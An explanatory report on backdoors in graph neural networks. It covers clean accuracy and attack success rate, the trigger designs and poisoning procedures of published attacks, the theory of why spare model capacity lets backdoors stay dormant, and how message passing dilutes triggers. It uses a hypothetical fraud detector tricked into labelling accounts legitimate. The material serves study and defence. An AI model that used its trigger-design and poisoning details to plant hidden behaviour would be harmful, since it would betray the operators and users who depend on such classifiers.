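# Why backdoors in graph neural networks stay dormant on clean inputs, and the security risk this creates

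## Graph neural networks, backdoors and how both are measured

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model for data that consist of things and the links between them, such as accounts and payments or atoms and bonds. A backdoor is a hidden behavior in a trained model that produces an output chosen by an attacker whenever the input contains a particular pattern. On other inputs, the model behaves as it should. Suppose a payment company uses a GNN to flag fraudulent accounts. Staff test the detector on accounts whose history they know, find that it catches most of the fraud, and put it into service. Months later, a fraudster opens an account and links it to three others in the pattern that triggers the backdoor. The detector labels the account legitimate, although it would have flagged it without those links.

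The example is hypothetical, but detectors of this kind exist. *Grad* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) tested one on data from WeChat Pay, a payment platform with billions of users, treating users as the nodes of a graph and transactions as its edges. Researchers have also carried out the attack, at least in the laboratory. In *Backdoor Attacks to Graph Neural Networks*, Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2021) planted backdoors in GNNs that classify Bitcoin transactions as licit or illicit and Twitter accounts as genuine or fake. They designed the backdoors to produce the harmless label.

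### Message passing

A graph is a set of nodes and a set of edges, each joining two nodes. Each node can also have features, a list of numbers that describe it. If a node represents a payment account, its features might be the account's age, its average payment and the number of countries it trades with. The symbol $x_v$ denotes the feature vector of node $v$, and $\mathcal{N}(v)$ denotes its neighbours, the nodes that share an edge with it.

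A classifier that looked only at $x_v$ would ignore the company an account keeps. A GNN brings that in through message passing, in which each node receives its neighbours' vectors and combines them with its own. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?*, write one layer of a widely used type, the graph convolutional network, as

$$h_v^{(k)} = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(W^{(k)} \cdot \mathrm{MEAN}\left\{h_u^{(k-1)} : u \in \mathcal{N}(v) \cup \{v\}\right\}\right)$$

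Here $h_v^{(k)}$ is the representation of node $v$ after layer $k$, and $h_v^{(0)}$ is the feature vector $x_v$. The layer first averages the node's vector with those of its neighbours, so an account with three trading partners gets the mean of four vectors. It then multiplies the result by a matrix $W^{(k)}$, whose entries are learned in training, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Other GNNs use a sum or maximum instead of the mean, or give some neighbours more weight than others.

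Bahi (2026) points out in *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* that the order of the neighbours makes no difference in this step, and that every node shares the same weights. Because the weights are shared, a company can train a model on today's accounts and run it on accounts that open next year. For the same reason, if the model learns a response from a handful of nodes, it can produce that response at every other node.

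One layer moves information along one edge. After two layers an account's representation reflects its partners' partners, and after $K$ layers it reflects everything within $K$ edges and nothing beyond. If the model has to label a whole graph, one more step, the readout, pools the final node vectors into a single vector:

$$h_G = \mathrm{READOUT}\left(\left\{h_v^{(K)} : v \in G\right\}\right)$$

A plain sum or average will do for this.

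GNNs mostly serve three tasks. Node classification predicts a label for a single node from its final representation. Graph classification predicts a label for an entire graph from the readout, such as whether a molecule is toxic. Link prediction scores whether an edge should exist between two nodes, such as a user and a film, usually from both nodes' representations. *Meta-learning optimizes predictions of missing links in real-world networks* (2025) uses the same averaging layer for link prediction. Whether a problem is node or graph classification depends partly on how an engineer sets it up. *Grad* classifies users as nodes in one big graph, whereas Zhang and colleagues extracted and classified a small graph for each Twitter account, containing the account, its followers and the people it follows.

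### The two conditions of a backdoor

Write $f$ for a trained model, $x$ for a clean input (one with no trigger attached) and $y$ for its true label. Let $x \oplus g$ be the same input with the trigger $g$ attached. Yang, Li and Li (2024), in *Graph Neural Backdoor*, a survey of the field, describe a backdoored model by two equations, which in this notation are

$$f(x) = y, \qquad f(x \oplus g) = y_t$$

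The label $y_t$ is the target class, the one the attacker wants triggered inputs to receive. In the payment example it is "legitimate".

The first equation is too strict if taken literally, because untampered models also get some clean inputs wrong. *Graph Backdoor* (Xi, Pang and colleagues, 2020) uses a better standard, under which the tampered model should give the same output on clean inputs as the model it replaced, including the same mistakes. This report therefore calls a backdoor dormant to the extent that the model's outputs on clean inputs match those of an untampered model.

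The trigger may be a small subgraph, a single extra node or a pattern of feature values. Zhang and colleagues picked some nodes in the input graph at random and rewired the connections among them into a fixed pattern. In node classification, the attacker more often attaches a few new nodes to an existing one, the victim node, and leaves the rest of the graph unchanged. Some attacks use the same trigger for every input, while others compute a new one each time.

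Backdoors in image classifiers date from 2017. The first two papers on GNN backdoors, by Zhang and colleagues and by Xi and colleagues, appeared in 2020, and each presented its attack as the first on GNNs.

### Clean accuracy and attack success rate

Each of the two conditions has its own measurement. Clean accuracy is the share of clean test inputs that the model classifies correctly. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test inputs that the model assigns to the target class:

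$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{\text{triggered inputs that the model assigns to } y_t}{\text{all triggered inputs in the test}}$$

Zhang and colleagues attach the trigger only to test graphs whose true label is not the target label. This is sensible because a legitimate account would get the label "legitimate" with or without a backdoor, so counting it would inflate the score.

Neither figure can be calculated from the other. The invented numbers below are for three fraud detectors, each tested on 1,000 clean accounts and 400 fraudulent accounts that carry the trigger.

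| Detector | Clean accounts classified correctly | Clean accuracy | Triggered frauds labelled legitimate | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 850 of 1,000 | 85% | 20 of 400 | 5% |
| Backdoored | 850 of 1,000 | 85% | 380 of 400 | 95% |
| Badly trained | 600 of 1,000 | 60% | 160 of 400 | 40% |

A company that measures only clean accuracy cannot tell the properly trained detector from the backdoored one. ASR alone is not enough either, as the badly trained detector shows. It has no backdoor, but it often misclassifies fraud, and because there are only two labels, each of those mistakes labels fraud as legitimate and counts as a successful attack. An ASR of 40% therefore means little without knowing how often the same model makes the same mistake when no trigger is present.

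Papers apply these definitions differently, so their figures are not always comparable. Zhang and colleagues use "clean accuracy" only for the model without a backdoor and call the same measure for the backdoored model "backdoor accuracy". Xi and colleagues report the difference between the two models' accuracies as the clean accuracy drop. For node classification, they compute ASR over all unlabelled nodes within $K$ edges of the trigger, and accuracy over the remaining unlabelled nodes. In *Trapping Attacker in Dilemma*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) instead split the test graph in half. They attach triggers, of three nodes each by default, to one half to measure ASR, and leave the other half clean to measure accuracy.

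Most papers use equal accuracy on clean inputs as evidence that a backdoor is dormant. This is good evidence, but it doesn't show that the backdoored and clean models give the same outputs. Two models can each be right on 85% of the same inputs and still disagree on up to 30% of them, if they are wrong about different ones. Comparing the two models' outputs directly would be a stricter test.

### Adversarial examples and other kinds of poisoning

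Backdoors are easy to confuse with adversarial examples, in which an attacker alters an input so that an honestly trained model misclassifies it. The difference is that a backdoor requires someone to interfere with the model or its training beforehand, while an adversarial example exploits a weakness the model already has. Zhang and colleagues add that an adversarial example needs a change optimised for each graph, while a backdoor uses the same trigger on every graph. That was true of their own attack but not of all backdoors, because Xi and colleagues' triggers are also tailored to each input.

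In practice the two effects can mix, because a trigger changes the graph and any change may cause a classifier to make a mistake. Showing the same triggered inputs to an honest model can separate them. Zhang and colleagues did this on a dataset of scientific collaborations. The honest model put 25% of the non-target graphs in the target class when they were clean and 52% when they carried the trigger, while the backdoored model put 75% of the triggered graphs there. The disturbance alone therefore accounted for more than half of the rise from 25% to 75%, so quoting 75% by itself would overstate the backdoor's contribution.

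The other related attack is data poisoning meant to make a model useless. Data poisoning means altering training data so that the resulting model behaves as the attacker wants, and it is also a common way to plant a backdoor. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, calls the kind that ruins a model availability poisoning and notes that ordinary performance metrics usually reveal it, since accuracy falls broadly. A backdoor attacker needs to keep clean accuracy high, because the company would probably never deploy the model if it dropped much.

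### Dormancy and trigger stealth

Researchers use "stealthy" for two different properties, which makes the word confusing in this literature. Zhang and colleagues call an attack stealthy when the model's accuracy on clean graphs stays the same, which is dormancy, a property of the model's outputs. *Effective backdoor attack on graph neural networks in link prediction tasks* (2024) claims better stealthiness because its trigger is only one node. This is trigger stealth, meaning how hard the trigger is to notice in the data. Researchers also use "evasiveness" inconsistently. Xi and colleagues use it for both properties, measuring it by the drop in clean accuracy and by how far the trigger shifts statistics such as the average number of edges per node. *Adaptive Backdoor Attacks with Reasonable Constraints on Graph Neural Networks* (2025) uses it for limits on the trigger and reports the accuracy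 drop separately.

A backdoor can be dormant on clean inputs and still have conspicuous triggers. In *Unnoticeable Backdoor Attacks on Graph Neural Networks*, Dai, Lin and colleagues (2023) ran Xi and colleagues' attack on a large citation network. The backdoored model scored 65.6% on clean nodes, and a model without the backdoor scored 65.5%, so by that measure the backdoor was fully dormant. But its triggers stood out because they joined dissimilar nodes, whereas linked nodes in real networks tend to resemble each other (homophily). When Dai and colleagues deleted the 10% of edges whose endpoints were least alike, ASR fell from 94.8% to 1.4%. Their own attack therefore makes the trigger nodes resemble the node they attach to. This improves trigger stealth, which is separate from how the model treats clean inputs.

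The two properties can also conflict. Zhang and colleagues want a trigger that is rare in clean graphs, so that the model can learn to tell it apart. If an attacker made the trigger so ordinary that clean inputs often contained it by chance, those inputs would activate the backdoor, and it would no longer be dormant.

### Two ways in

An attacker has to act both before deployment, to get the response into the model, and afterwards, to put the trigger into an input. NIST describes backdoor poisoning as the only attack in the literature that needs control over both training and test data. On a graph, the second step can be fairly easy. For example, a fraudster controls their own account and can open others to link to it.

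An attacker can take the earlier step by poisoning the training data and letting the company train the model itself. In Dai and colleagues' version, the attacker can see the training graph and, within a limited budget, can attach triggers to some nodes and give those nodes the target label, without knowing what kind of GNN the company will use. They argue that social networks are exposed to this because platforms collect many of their labels from user reports, which attackers can file, and because fake accounts can supply the trigger. Zhang and colleagues make a similar point about training graphs that users contribute. In clean-label attacks, the attacker leaves the labels unchanged but typically needs more poisoned examples. It is less clear how hard these attacks would be against a real platform. The poisoning incidents that NIST lists involved a chatbot, a spam filter and a malware-scanning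 service, and none is a GNN case.

An attacker can instead tamper with the model. Developers often start from a GNN that someone else has trained, add a small classifier of their own on top and then fine-tune, which means training a little further on their own data. Xi and colleagues' attacker takes such a pre-trained model, changes its parameters and passes it on. The attacker leaves the architecture alone because a change there would be noticeable to anyone who checked the model against its specification. The attack requires a developer to adopt the model and a sample of data from the eventual task, often as little as 1% of it, but the attacker does not need to know which classifier the developer will add or how the fine-tuning will be done. A dishonest contractor is in an even stronger position, as the survey by Yang and colleagues notes, because a company that outsources training hands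 over both the data and the training procedure.

How the backdoor got in also determines where a defender can look for it. If the attacker poisoned the data, the triggers and false labels are in the company's own training set, where an inspection might find them. If the attacker tampered with the model, the company's data can be clean, and a defender can detect the backdoor only by examining the model itself or how it behaves when it receives a trigger.

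## How training gives one model two behaviours

Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce a loss, which measures how far the model's outputs are from the labels on the training examples. An attacker can plant a backdoor without changing this procedure by adding examples that carry both the trigger and the target label. Ordinary training on the whole set can then produce a model that classifies clean inputs correctly and outputs the target label when the trigger is present.

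Let $\theta$ stand for all the weights, $f_\theta$ for the model with those weights, $C$ for the clean training examples and $P$ for the inputs that the attacker poisons. The loss on one example is $\ell$, usually cross-entropy, which is large when the model gives the listed label a low probability. Training then minimises

$$L(\theta) = \sum_{(x,y)\in C} \ell\big(f_\theta(x),\, y\big) \;+\; \sum_{x\in P} \ell\big(f_\theta(x\oplus g),\, y_t\big)$$

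A company training on poisoned data never sees these two sums separately. Its software goes through a single list of examples in small random batches. For each batch, it calculates how the loss would change with each weight, then moves the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.

Training therefore also optimises for normal behaviour on clean inputs. Suppose the list holds 950 clean accounts and 50 poisoned ones. A model that labelled every account "legitimate" would make the second sum small, but it would misclassify every fraudulent account among the clean ones, so the first sum would be large. Training moves away from such a model for the same reason it would on honest data. The attacker doesn't have to repair the model's accuracy afterwards, because the clean examples maintain it throughout training.

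One set of weights can make both sums small only if the model can tell the two kinds of input apart. For a fraudulent account $x$, the first sum is low if the model outputs "fraud" for $x$, and the second is low if it outputs "legitimate" for $x \oplus g$. These are different inputs, so a function can give them different outputs. To do this, the model needs some internal quantity that stays near zero on clean inputs but becomes large enough to outweigh the evidence of fraud when the trigger is present. If the trigger never reached the account's representation, for example because it was more than $K$ edges away, the model would get identical information with two different labels and could not fit both. It would usually fit the clean label, because there are more clean examples.

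The false label matters too. Suppose the attacker attaches the trigger only to legitimate accounts and leaves their labels alone. The model can already classify those accounts from their ordinary features, so the second sum is small before the model learns anything about the trigger, and there is little pressure to learn it. *Poisoning the Inner Prediction Logic of Graph Neural Networks* (2026) reports this failure in GNNs. It tested three leading graph attacks, and a fourth designed for truthful labels, on a citation network called Pubmed. All four worked poorly when the labels stayed truthful, which the paper attributes to the low importance the models gave the trigger.

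### A trigger that clean graphs rarely contain

Zhang and colleagues use the poisoned objective unchanged. By default, they attach the trigger to 5% of the training graphs, give those graphs the target label and train in the usual way. Only the trigger needs designing, and they want it to be rare in clean graphs. They generate it at random, joining each pair of its nodes with a fixed probability. A subgraph with every pair of nodes joined would usually be rare enough, but a defender could search for it.

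Two of their experiments support the argument about rarity. In one, purely random triggers had higher success rates than triggers from two generators that imitate real networks, for instance by producing a few highly connected hubs. In the other, they deleted edges from the Twitter graphs to vary their density (the share of node pairs that an edge joins), while keeping the trigger's density at 0.3. The attack generally became less successful as the clean graphs grew denser. Its success also dipped at exactly 0.3, where the trigger and the clean graphs were equally dense, because a trigger that resembles its surroundings is harder for the model to pick out.

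The model doesn't necessarily learn the exact trigger pattern. When Zhang and colleagues generated a new random trigger of the same size and density for every Twitter graph, the attack worked about as well as with one fixed trigger (81% against 82%). They suspect that the random triggers are structurally alike. If so, the model may be responding to any unusually dense patch, since their default trigger had a density of 0.8 and the Twitter graphs averaged 0.52. Such a backdoor would be easier to set off by accident than one that required the exact pattern.

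### Agreement with the original model

Xi and colleagues start from a finished GNN with weights $\theta_\circ$ and alter it. In their attack, which they call GTA (for "graph trojaning attack"), $f_\theta(G)$ is the vector that the GNN computes for a graph $G$, and $h$ is the classifier that a developer later puts on top. They state the attacker's two conditions as

$$h\big(f_\theta(G\oplus g)\big) = y_t, \qquad h\big(f_\theta(G)\big) = h\big(f_{\theta_\circ}(G)\big)$$

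These are the two conditions of a backdoor given earlier, except that on clean graphs the backdoored model must match the original GNN's output rather than the true label.

The attacker doesn't know $h$ and so cannot optimise these conditions directly. Xi and colleagues replace them with two losses on the vectors themselves:

$$\ell_{\mathrm{atk}} = \mathbb{E}\,\big\| f_\theta(G\oplus g) - f_\theta(G') \big\|, \qquad \ell_{\mathrm{ret}} = \mathbb{E}\,\big\| f_\theta(G) - f_{\theta_\circ}(G) \big\|$$

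The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over the attacker's sample of graphs. In the attack loss, $G$ comes from outside the target class and $G'$ from inside it, so the loss is small when the model gives triggered graphs vectors similar to those of genuine target-class graphs. The retention loss is small when clean graphs keep their original vectors.

To preserve clean behaviour, Zhang and colleagues' objective compares the model's predictions with the true labels, so the backdoored model can be as accurate as a clean model while making different mistakes. GTA's retention loss instead compares the model with its version from before the attack, and it rises whenever a clean graph's vector changes, even if the predicted label stays correct. This is closer to dormancy as defined earlier, but it only covers the graphs that the attacker has. In one test on molecules, the drop in clean accuracy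 shrank from 1.4% to 0.2% when Xi and colleagues gave the attacker 5% of the downstream data instead of 1%.

The published account of how GTA trains the model has a gap. Xi and colleagues describe an attacker who alternates between updating the weights and updating the trigger, but in their algorithm the weight update lowers only the retention loss. They write that loss as a function of the trigger, yet their formula for graph classification doesn't contain the trigger and is already exactly zero at the original weights $\theta_\circ$. If the algorithm is taken literally, a run that started from $\theta_\circ$ would never change the model. The attacker would only be searching for subgraphs that make an unmodified GNN misclassify, which would be adversarial examples and not a backdoor.

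Their appendix adds a term for how changing the trigger would affect the next weight update, but this doesn't solve the problem, because that term is also zero if the retention loss doesn't depend on the trigger. In the node classification version, the printed retention loss does include the trigger, but it counts only nodes more than $K$ edges from the trigger, which the trigger doesn't affect in a $K$-layer GNN.

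The model probably learns both behaviours in a step that the paper describes in words. About every 20 iterations, the attacker replaces the current model with one "thoroughly trained based on the current trigger". Xi and colleagues don't give a separate loss for this training. To teach the model the trigger, the loss would have to include both aims, for example as $\ell_{\mathrm{ret}} + \lambda\,\ell_{\mathrm{atk}}$, where $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. This formula is a reconstruction, but it has the same structure as the poisoned objective, with one part for clean graphs and one for triggered graphs.

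In their experiments, Xi and colleagues found a trade-off between attack success and clean accuracy. When they ran more retention steps for each trigger step, the attack succeeded less often and the model lost less clean accuracy. In graph classification, larger triggers raised the success rate but slightly reduced clean accuracy. The researchers suggest that recognising a larger pattern takes up more of the model's capacity, leaving less for the main task.

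They also suggest that backdoors work because of the model's capacity. A GNN flexible enough to distinguish many graphs may have room to memorise the triggered ones without harming its performance on the rest. To test this, they attacked networks with one, two and three layers. With more layers, the attack success rate rose from 95.4% to 99.1%, and clean accuracy also rose. The evidence is thin because it comes from three networks on one task, and adding a layer also changes how far information travels. However, research on classifiers in general gives a precise version of the idea that spare capacity makes room for a backdoor.

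### A direction that clean data never use

In *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, Manoj and Blum (2021) analyse data poisoning for classifiers with two labels. They model a trigger as a patch function, which maps an input $x$ to the patched input, written $x \oplus g$ here. The patch must not change the input's true label. For example, a fraudulent account is still fraudulent after its owner links it to three others, so the model is wrong if it then classifies the account as legitimate.

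A simple example is a linear classifier, which multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and checks whether the total is positive. Take a fraud detector with two features. The first, $x_1$, summarises the real evidence and runs from $-3$ to $-1$ for fraudulent accounts and from $1$ to $3$ for legitimate ones. The second, $x_2$, counts a kind of link that ordinary customers never form, so it is zero for every clean account. The trigger is one added link of this kind. A clean detector could use the score $x_1$, while a backdoored one could use $x_1 + 6x_2$.

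| Account | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Honest score | Backdoored score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, legitimate | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Clean, fraudulent | −3 | 0 | −3 | −3 |
| Fraudulent, with trigger | −3 | 1 | −3 | 3 |

The two detectors give every clean account exactly the same score. This is stronger than equal accuracy, because it means no test on clean accounts could tell them apart.

Training can arrive at the large weight on $x_2$ because clean examples do nothing to prevent it. Write $s = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ for the score. The effect of the weight $w_2$ on one example's loss is

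$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w_2} = \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial s}\cdot x_2$$

For a clean account $x_2 = 0$, so the whole expression is zero and clean accounts have no effect on $w_2$, however many there are. A poisoned account with features $(-3, 1)$ and the label "legitimate" pushes $w_2$ up. It also pushes $w_1$ down, because it pairs strong evidence of fraud with the wrong label, but the clean accounts counteract that change. Once $w_2$ is large enough to give the poisoned account a positive score, the account's loss is small and its effect on both weights fades.

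Manoj and Blum prove this in general. Suppose that inputs have $d$ features but that clean data only vary along $s$ directions, with $s < d$. Let $w^*$ be the weights of the true classifier, $R$ the largest score, ignoring sign, that it gives a clean training example, and $u$ a direction of length one that clean data never use. If the trigger moves an input a distance $a$ along $u$ and the target label is the positive one, the weights

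$$\hat{w} = w^* + \frac{2R}{a}\,u$$

leave clean scores unchanged and add $2R$ to every triggered score. No clean score in the sample is below $-R$, so the triggered versions all come out positive. In the table $R$ is 3 and $a$ is 1, which gives the weight of 6. Other weights may also fit the poisoned training set perfectly, and training might find those instead. The theorem therefore guarantees a small error on clean data, and not the exact match that this particular solution achieves.

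The attacker doesn't need to know which directions are unused. If $d$ is large enough compared with $s$, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to all the directions that clean data use, and Manoj and Blum show that it will serve as a trigger with high probability. They originally required $d$ to be at least of the order of $s\log(s/\delta)/\gamma^2$, where $\delta$ is the permitted chance of failure and $\gamma$ is the margin, the distance between the clean data and the decision boundary. *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science*, Manoj's 2025 doctoral thesis, reduces this to $(s + \log(1/\delta))/\gamma^2$.

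Zhang and colleagues prefer a rare subgraph as the trigger, which looks like the same idea applied to graphs. A pattern that clean graphs never contain resembles a feature that is always zero. The analogy is loose because a GNN has no separate input for each possible subgraph. It has to learn to detect the trigger with weights that it also uses for everything else.

### Memorization capacity

Manoj and Blum extend the argument beyond linear classifiers with a quantity they call memorization capacity. It depends on the true classifier $h^*$, the set $\mathcal{H}$ of classifiers that training can choose from, and the distribution of clean data. The set $\mathcal{H}$ can memorise $k$ separate groups of inputs on top of $h^*$ if, for every way of assigning one label to each group, it contains a classifier that gives the groups those labels and still agrees with $h^*$ on clean data with probability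 1. The memorization capacity is the largest $k$ for which such groups exist.

For a backdoor, the relevant group is all the inputs the attacker could produce by applying the trigger to examples from outside the target class. Manoj and Blum prove that a successful attack exists if the capacity for such groups is at least one. If the capacity is zero, no attack can meet their definition of success. If it is at least $k$, an attacker can plant $k$ backdoors with different triggers at once.

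The proof of necessity also shows how much accuracy a model loses on clean inputs when an attacker uses a trigger that occurs in clean data. Suppose that 2% of clean inputs look like triggered ones but belong outside the target class. If the model assigns 95% of these inputs to the target class, as it does with real triggered inputs, it misclassifies 1.9% of clean inputs. The attacker can avoid these errors only by using a trigger that has zero probability of occurring in clean data.

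In the linear case above, the capacity is at least $d - s$, the number of unused directions. It falls to zero if clean data fill a solid convex region, such as a ball, and the decision boundary runs through it. A linear classifier then cannot change its output on any group of inputs without tilting the boundary, and any tilt misclassifies some clean inputs.

A model that is more flexible than its task requires can hold a backdoor even when the data leave no gaps. Manoj and Blum give an example in which clean inputs are spread evenly over the interval from 0 to 1. The true labels switch between positive and negative at most $s$ times along the interval, and the learner may choose classifiers with up to $d$ switches. The capacity is at least $(d-s)/2$, rounded down, because the learner can use two spare switches to flip the label of a single point, which has probability zero.

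Zero capacity does not guarantee safety, because Manoj and Blum count an attack as successful only if the attacker can make the errors on both clean and triggered inputs as small as desired. Where the theorem rules out such an attack, an attacker who accepts losing a point of clean accuracy, or succeeding only 80% of the time, may still manage a weaker one.

### Why the number of poisoned examples matters

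The number of poisoned examples that Manoj and Blum's attacker needs is of the order of

$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon_{\mathrm{adv}}}\left(\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal{H}) + \log\frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

Here $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{adv}}$ is the share of triggered inputs on which the attack may fail, and $\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal{H})$, the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, is the largest number of points that classifiers in $\mathcal{H}$ can label in every possible way. This dimension measures the flexibility of $\mathcal{H}$, and the memorization capacity can never exceed it. The size of the clean training set doesn't appear in the formula, so if 500 poisoned accounts are enough among 10,000 accounts (5%), they are also enough among 10 million (0.005%).

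This follows from the training method that Manoj and Blum assume, empirical risk minimisation, which picks a classifier with the fewest errors on the training set. They also assume that some classifier makes no errors on the clean and poisoned examples together, so the learner has to fit every poisoned example, however rare. It is in effect learning a second rule, that triggered inputs are legitimate, and how reliably this rule generalises depends on the number of poisoned examples. Adding clean examples doesn't weaken the rule, because they contain no triggers and so never contradict it.

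Real training may stop before the model fits every example, or penalise large weights so heavily that the model doesn't fit a few odd ones. The fraction of poisoned examples could then matter again. *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (2023) lists this fraction among the factors that determine how well an attack works. Its upper bound on the error for triggered inputs becomes looser as the fraction shrinks, though a loose bound doesn't show that the attack fails. In GNN experiments, Zhang and colleagues found that attacks succeed more often when the attacker poisons a larger fraction of the graphs. However, in a training set of fixed size, the number of poisoned graphs rises with the fraction, so these experiments don't separate the two effects.

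Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025) prove in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* that a single poisoned example can be enough to plant a backdoor. The attacker compensates for having only one example by making it large, meaning that its feature values lie far from zero. In their result for linear classifiers, the required size grows roughly in proportion to the number of training examples, unless the poisoned example lies entirely in a direction that clean data don't use. An example that large might be detectable as an outlier, but Peinemann and colleagues don't study detection.

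### When contamination shows

A learner who knows the margin $\gamma$ of the clean data can sometimes detect poisoning during training. Suppose the learner accepts only classifiers that score every positive training example at least 1 and every negative one at most $-1$, with a weight vector of length at most $1/\gamma$. Such a classifier exists for the clean data, but Manoj and Blum prove that none exists once the training set contains enough poisoned examples, provided that the trigger moves an input by no more than $\gamma$.

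The trigger has to raise a fraudulent account's score from $-1$ or below to $1$ or above, a change of at least 2. A linear score changes by at most the length of the weight vector times the distance moved. If the trigger moves the account by at most $\gamma$, the weight vector must therefore have a length of at least $2/\gamma$, which is twice the limit. In the fraud example, the margin is 1 and the trigger moves the account by 1, so the limit on the weights is also 1, but the backdoor needed a weight of 6. A learner who enforces the limit cannot fit some of the training examples, which exposes the contamination.

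The test misses triggers larger than the margin. It also relies on clean data that a classifier can separate perfectly. A real payment network has noisy labels, so some examples would be impossible to fit even if nobody had tampered with them.

Manoj and Blum also consider a learner who knows which triggers an attacker could use and trains against all of them. For each training example, this learner counts an error if any of these triggers could make the model give a label other than the listed one. If the lowest achievable error is small, the resulting classifier resists all of these triggers; otherwise, the learner rejects the training set as corrupted. In their experiment on images of handwritten digits, the training error rose with the share of poisoned images. The method would be harder to apply to graphs, where the possible triggers could include a vast number of small subgraphs. Manoj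 and Blum warn that minimising the error may be computationally intractable even for simpler data.

They then ask whether a learner could resist backdoors without finding the poisoned examples, and answer roughly no. If an algorithm can filter out enough of the poisoned data, training on the rest against all permitted triggers produces a robust classifier. Conversely, a robust classifier can be used as a filter. It gives a fraud carrying the trigger its true label, which conflicts with the false label in the training set and so marks the example as suspect.

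The equivalence is only approximate. Filtering leads to robust learning when at most a third of the data are poisoned. Robust learning leads to filtering when at most a sixth are, and it requires a learning algorithm that tolerates twice the actual share of poisoned data. The equivalence also concerns how much data each task needs, and it extends to computing time only where the learner can train against triggers efficiently. Still, it suggests that a defence that makes training safe without identifying the poisoned examples is also, at least implicitly, solving the filtering problem.

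### Later theory and the step to graphs

Real data usually vary at least slightly in every direction, but later work shows that a trigger can also use a direction in which clean data vary little. *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* finds that the best direction for a trigger is the one in which the density of clean data falls fastest. For normally distributed data, this is the direction of smallest variance. Manoj and Blum's unused direction is the extreme case, in which the variance is zero.

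*When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about low-variance directions and adds two results on the strength of the trigger in training. First, with a fixed fraction of poisoned data, a stronger trigger raises clean accuracy. This agrees with the account of the two weights above, because the model fits a strong trigger quickly, and the mislabelled examples then stop distorting the weights that clean inputs rely on. Second, beyond a certain strength, a stronger training trigger weakens the backdoor. The model fits the poisoned examples so easily that it learns only a small weight for the trigger, so a test trigger of fixed size has less effect. The paper confirms the rise in clean accuracy for a linear classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images.

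Peinemann and colleagues strengthen the case for exact dormancy by proving that a linear model trained with a single poisoned example gives the same outputs on clean data as the clean model, provided the example lies entirely in a direction that clean data don't use. Unlike a real account with a trigger attached, such an example has no ordinary features that could change the other weights. They also bound the damage when clean data do use the direction. For the best possible predictors, the difference in clean error shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the size of the training set. They extend the attack to multi-layer ReLU networks under the extra assumption that the attacker knows how sharply the model's output can change near the poisoned example.

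None of this automatically applies to GNNs. Manoj and Blum consider only two labels and assume that the learner can choose the true classifier. They note that their results don't automatically cover deep networks, because the results rely on a link between flexibility and generalisation that doesn't explain how deep networks generalise. They also don't compute the memorization capacity of any GNN. Their definition would allow it, since a patch function could add nodes and edges to a graph, but someone would have to work out which groups of graphs a message-passing network can memorise without changing its outputs on other graphs.

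The closest theory for graphs concerns defence. Gosch, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2024) give the first certificates for GNNs against poisoning, including backdoors, in *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*. A certificate is a proof that no attack within stated limits can change a given prediction. To obtain one, they approximate the training of a very wide network with a simpler mathematical object, the neural tangent kernel, and then search over all permitted changes to the training data. Their analysis accounts for the graph's structure but assumes the attacker can alter only the features of existing nodes, so it doesn't cover the attacks of Zhang and colleagues or of Xi and colleagues, which change the connections between nodes.

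In node classification, all the inputs belong to one graph, so a trigger attached to one account can also change what the model computes for neighbouring accounts that have no trigger. This breaks the assumption in Manoj and Blum's framework that patching one input leaves the others unchanged.

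## How message passing confines the trigger's effect

A trigger node can influence a victim only through the edges that connect them, so it cannot affect nodes that are too far away. Every layer also mixes the trigger's features with those of ordinary neighbours, which may dilute them too much to change the victim's label.

### One averaging layer

Take a fraud detector with a single layer, which averages each account's features with those of its neighbours and leaves out the ReLU step. Feature $a$ summarises the ordinary evidence and is negative for accounts that look fraudulent. Feature $b$ is zero for every clean account, like the unused direction in the linear classifier above. The detector computes

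$$\text{score} = \mathrm{mean}(a) + 8\,\mathrm{mean}(b)$$

and labels the account "legitimate", the target class, if the score is positive.

A fraudulent account and its four neighbours all have $a=-1$, so the account scores $-1$. The fraudster then links it to one trigger account with $a=0$ and $b=1$. The average now covers six accounts, and the score becomes

$$\frac{-5+8}{6} = +0.5$$

The backdoor works. If the fraudulent account had 20 neighbours instead of four, the same trigger would give

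$$\frac{-21+8}{22} \approx -0.59$$

and the detector would still flag the account. In this example, the fraudster needs more than one trigger account for every eight ordinary accounts in the average. One is enough for a victim with up to six neighbours, while a victim with 20 needs three.

As in the earlier linear example, the large weight has no effect on clean accounts, because $b$ is zero for every node in the average. A clean account with $\mathrm{mean}(a)=-1$ could activate the backdoor only if $\mathrm{mean}(b)$ exceeded 0.125. In real data, $b$ might not be exactly zero, and borderline accounts would then be the most exposed. An account with $\mathrm{mean}(a)=-0.1$ would activate the backdoor if $\mathrm{mean}(b)$ exceeded 0.0125.

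A larger weight would overcome the dilution but make accidental activation easier. With a weight of 30, one trigger account would raise the score of the victim with 20 neighbours to about 0.41, enough for the attack to succeed. But the threshold for accidental activation at $\mathrm{mean}(a)=-1$ would fall from 0.125 to about 0.033.

### Dilution in larger models

In the example, the trigger weakens as the victim's degree (its number of edges) rises. Putting the trigger in the victim's own features doesn't avoid this. *Adaptive Backdoor Attacks with Reasonable Constraints on Graph Neural Networks* notes that averaging with neighbours weakens a node's own features too. If the fraudulent account with 20 neighbours had $b=1$ itself and no trigger account, it would score about $-0.62$.

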